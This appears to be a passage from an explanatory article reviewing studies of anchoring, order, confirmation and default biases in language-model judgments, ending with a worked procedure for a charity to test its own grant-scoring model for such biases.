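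Jhang (November 2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer and older models: gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the anchor to a random-number generator and others to a reliable source. The models did not respond uniformly to this difference.

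With random anchors, the average anchoring index was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B but 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, and it was also small for gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and rose to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. Several models knew many of the facts, so the low figures may not hold for questions the models can't answer.

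### Earlier grades influence later ones

When a model grades work, the fair grade is often a matter of judgement, so knowledge protects it less against these errors. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked models to grade texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from scores below the pass mark. Each text was the same in every prompt.

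| Model | Change in average grade | Change in share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | 0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4 points |

The fall in the average grade was larger than chance would explain in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, though only barely for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. An earlier grade is usually evidence of quality, and nobody told the models that these grades were random, so the shift may be reasonable. It is still a problem for an organisation that wants an independent second opinion.

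The earlier score may not have been the whole cause, since the prompts also said that the text was a revision. For one story, GPT-4.1 responded almost identically to earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9, so it may have been reacting to the fact that the text had failed before rather than to the exact score. For a summary, its grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which looks more like ordinary anchoring.

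Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify real marketing messages that people had already labelled. Showing it a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%, and a warning to ignore such information prevented this loss. A similar warning did not help when GPT-4.1 graded the summary, and asking for step-by-step analysis made the shift in its scores larger. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is more dependable than any of these instructions.

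### Confirmation bias depends on the task

In Kraishan's scenarios, the average score for confirmation bias was −0.139, and all seven models tended in the opposite direction from the human pattern. With only five scenarios, the result was not statistically reliable. A negative score doesn't mean a model is unbiased, because an irrelevant change in the scenario still affected its answer.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested how language models search for evidence, using Wason's 2-4-6 task with new rules. The models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and three sizes of Qwen3. Every model proposed more sets of numbers that fitted its current guess about the rule than sets that conflicted with it.

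Reasoning helped the Qwen3 models find the rule but did not make them test their guesses more critically. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio of sets that conflicted with its guess to sets that fit it fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Klayman and Ha showed that a low ratio isn't an error in itself, but most of the rules here were broad, which makes testing sets that fit the guess less useful.

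Two prompts based on research with people helped models that used reasoning. One told models to try a set with an opposite property, and the other asked for two complementary rules, as in the DAX and MED version. The average success rate of these models rose from 42% to 56%. Among models that did not use reasoning, the first prompt helped a little and the second lowered success from about 19% to 13%.

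### Order effects go in both directions

Order affected the results in several studies, but the position with the advantage differed between them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026) placed the same piece of evidence at different positions in a list of ten. In four of the systems tested, including Qwen3 with and without reasoning, the evidence moved beliefs more when it came first. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (September 2026) also found a primacy effect in Gemma 4, but its size varied at least fivefold between prompts.

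*Same evidence, different judgments* (September 2026) found that an image or recording that conflicted with a text had more influence when it came last. The models included Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2-Audio. When both pieces of evidence were text, swapping their order changed the results by between −11 and +56 percentage points, with no consistent direction.

The order of answer options, as distinct from the order of evidence, also has large effects. In *CogBias* (April 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the pair changed the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. On opinion questions, all three picked the first option more than three-quarters of the time. Jev leaned towards the second option in a choice between two safety programmes. It chose the programme that prevented more harm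 99.6% of the time when that programme came second, but 65.6% when it came first.

### Defaults depend on the wording and the source

A default can influence a model because it looks like advice, so Jhang tested the possible causes separately. Each prompt presented an everyday decision between two options and described one as the current arrangement, a prefilled default or the choice of an adviser who knew the person's circumstances. The prompts specified that chance had determined the current arrangement and the default. The model then gave the probability that a particular option was better for the person.

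None of the planned tests confirmed that the current arrangement or the default had an effect. Advice had a large effect, moving the average probability by more than five points in every configuration. Jhang asked which option was better, not which one the model would choose, so these results don't show that models ignore defaults.

Models do follow some defaults when they make the choice themselves. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (October 2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B. In one game, the model decided how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a shared pool. The researchers measured how much more likely it was to choose a number when that number was already filled in:

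pull = probability with the default − probability without it

If a model takes 18 tokens 20% of the time without a default and 70% of the time when 18 is filled in, the default's pull is 0.5, the difference between the two rates. The average pull was positive for all six defaults in this game, even 26, which no sensible strategy would lead a model to choose. But the pull on the same model could be strong or almost absent, depending on which sentence was used. Telling models to select whatever number they preferred weakened the pull.

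These two studies are compatible. Prefilled values may influence models mainly when the wording suggests that someone recommends them, although the tasks also differed in other ways. An organisation should also test defaults in the software the model will use. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026) notes that a bias found in a single text prompt may not persist when a model works through a graphical interface.

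### Two thousand ways to test for anchoring

Testing another prompt takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can easily keep trying until they get the result they expect. Vaccaro (June 2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated the danger with nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families. The demonstration combined the models with three system prompts, three distances for the anchors, three ways of presenting them, five questions and two rules for outliers:

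9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 combinations

Each combination was a reasonable way to test for anchoring, but the indices ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different families and truthfully reported human-like anchoring in all of them, or picked other combinations and reported none.

Some of this spread must reflect real differences between models and questions. Researchers can address this by reporting those differences and choosing the models, prompts, settings and exclusions before they collect data. Vaccaro also wants them to disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. Jhang registered 45 tests in advance, and 11 held up. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had decided would matter, and it did not concern anchoring or defaults.

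### A test for one deployed model

Because results vary so much with the model and the prompt, an organisation needs to test its own system. Suppose a charity uses a model to score grant applications out of 100 and mark each one "fund" or "reject". The charity can proceed as follows:

1. Write 30 new applications like the real ones, each with one favourable and one unfavourable reference.
2. Make eight versions of each, by combining two irrelevant numbers (a random-number generator produced 20 or 80), two orders of the references and two defaults ("fund" or "reject" already ticked).
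3. Run every version ten times in separate calls, with the prompt and settings the charity really uses. That makes 30 × 8 × 10 = 2,400 calls.
4. Compare the two halves of the results for each feature. Every other feature is balanced between the halves.

The charity also needs to know how much the model's answers vary when nothing changes. Suppose repeated scores for an identical prompt have a standard deviation of 4 points, and one repeat in ten goes against the model's usual decision. The results might be:

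| What changes | Results | Shift | Shift that chance would rarely exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number: 80 or 20 | Average score 63.0 or 60.0 | +3.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Favourable reference: last or first | Average score 61.4 or 61.6 | −0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Ticked box: "fund" or "reject" | 52% or 44% funded | +8 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |

The random number and the ticked box clearly influence the model on these 30 applications. The 3-point shift is smaller than the ordinary scatter of 4 points, so nobody would notice it from a few answers. Averaging ten answers to each application would reduce the scatter to about 1.3 points but leave the shift at 3.

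The last column allows only for variation between repeated calls. To judge how the model would treat other applications, the charity should calculate the shift for each of the 30 separately. If those shifts have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average effect of the number on similar applications is probably between 1 and 5 points. The separate shifts may also show order effects that cancel out in the average, for instance if putting the favourable reference last raises some scores by 4 points and lowers others by 4.

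The charity can then remove stray numbers and ticked boxes from the prompt and, if order affects the scores, average the scores from both orders. It should run the test again whenever it rewrites the prompt or the developer updates the model.
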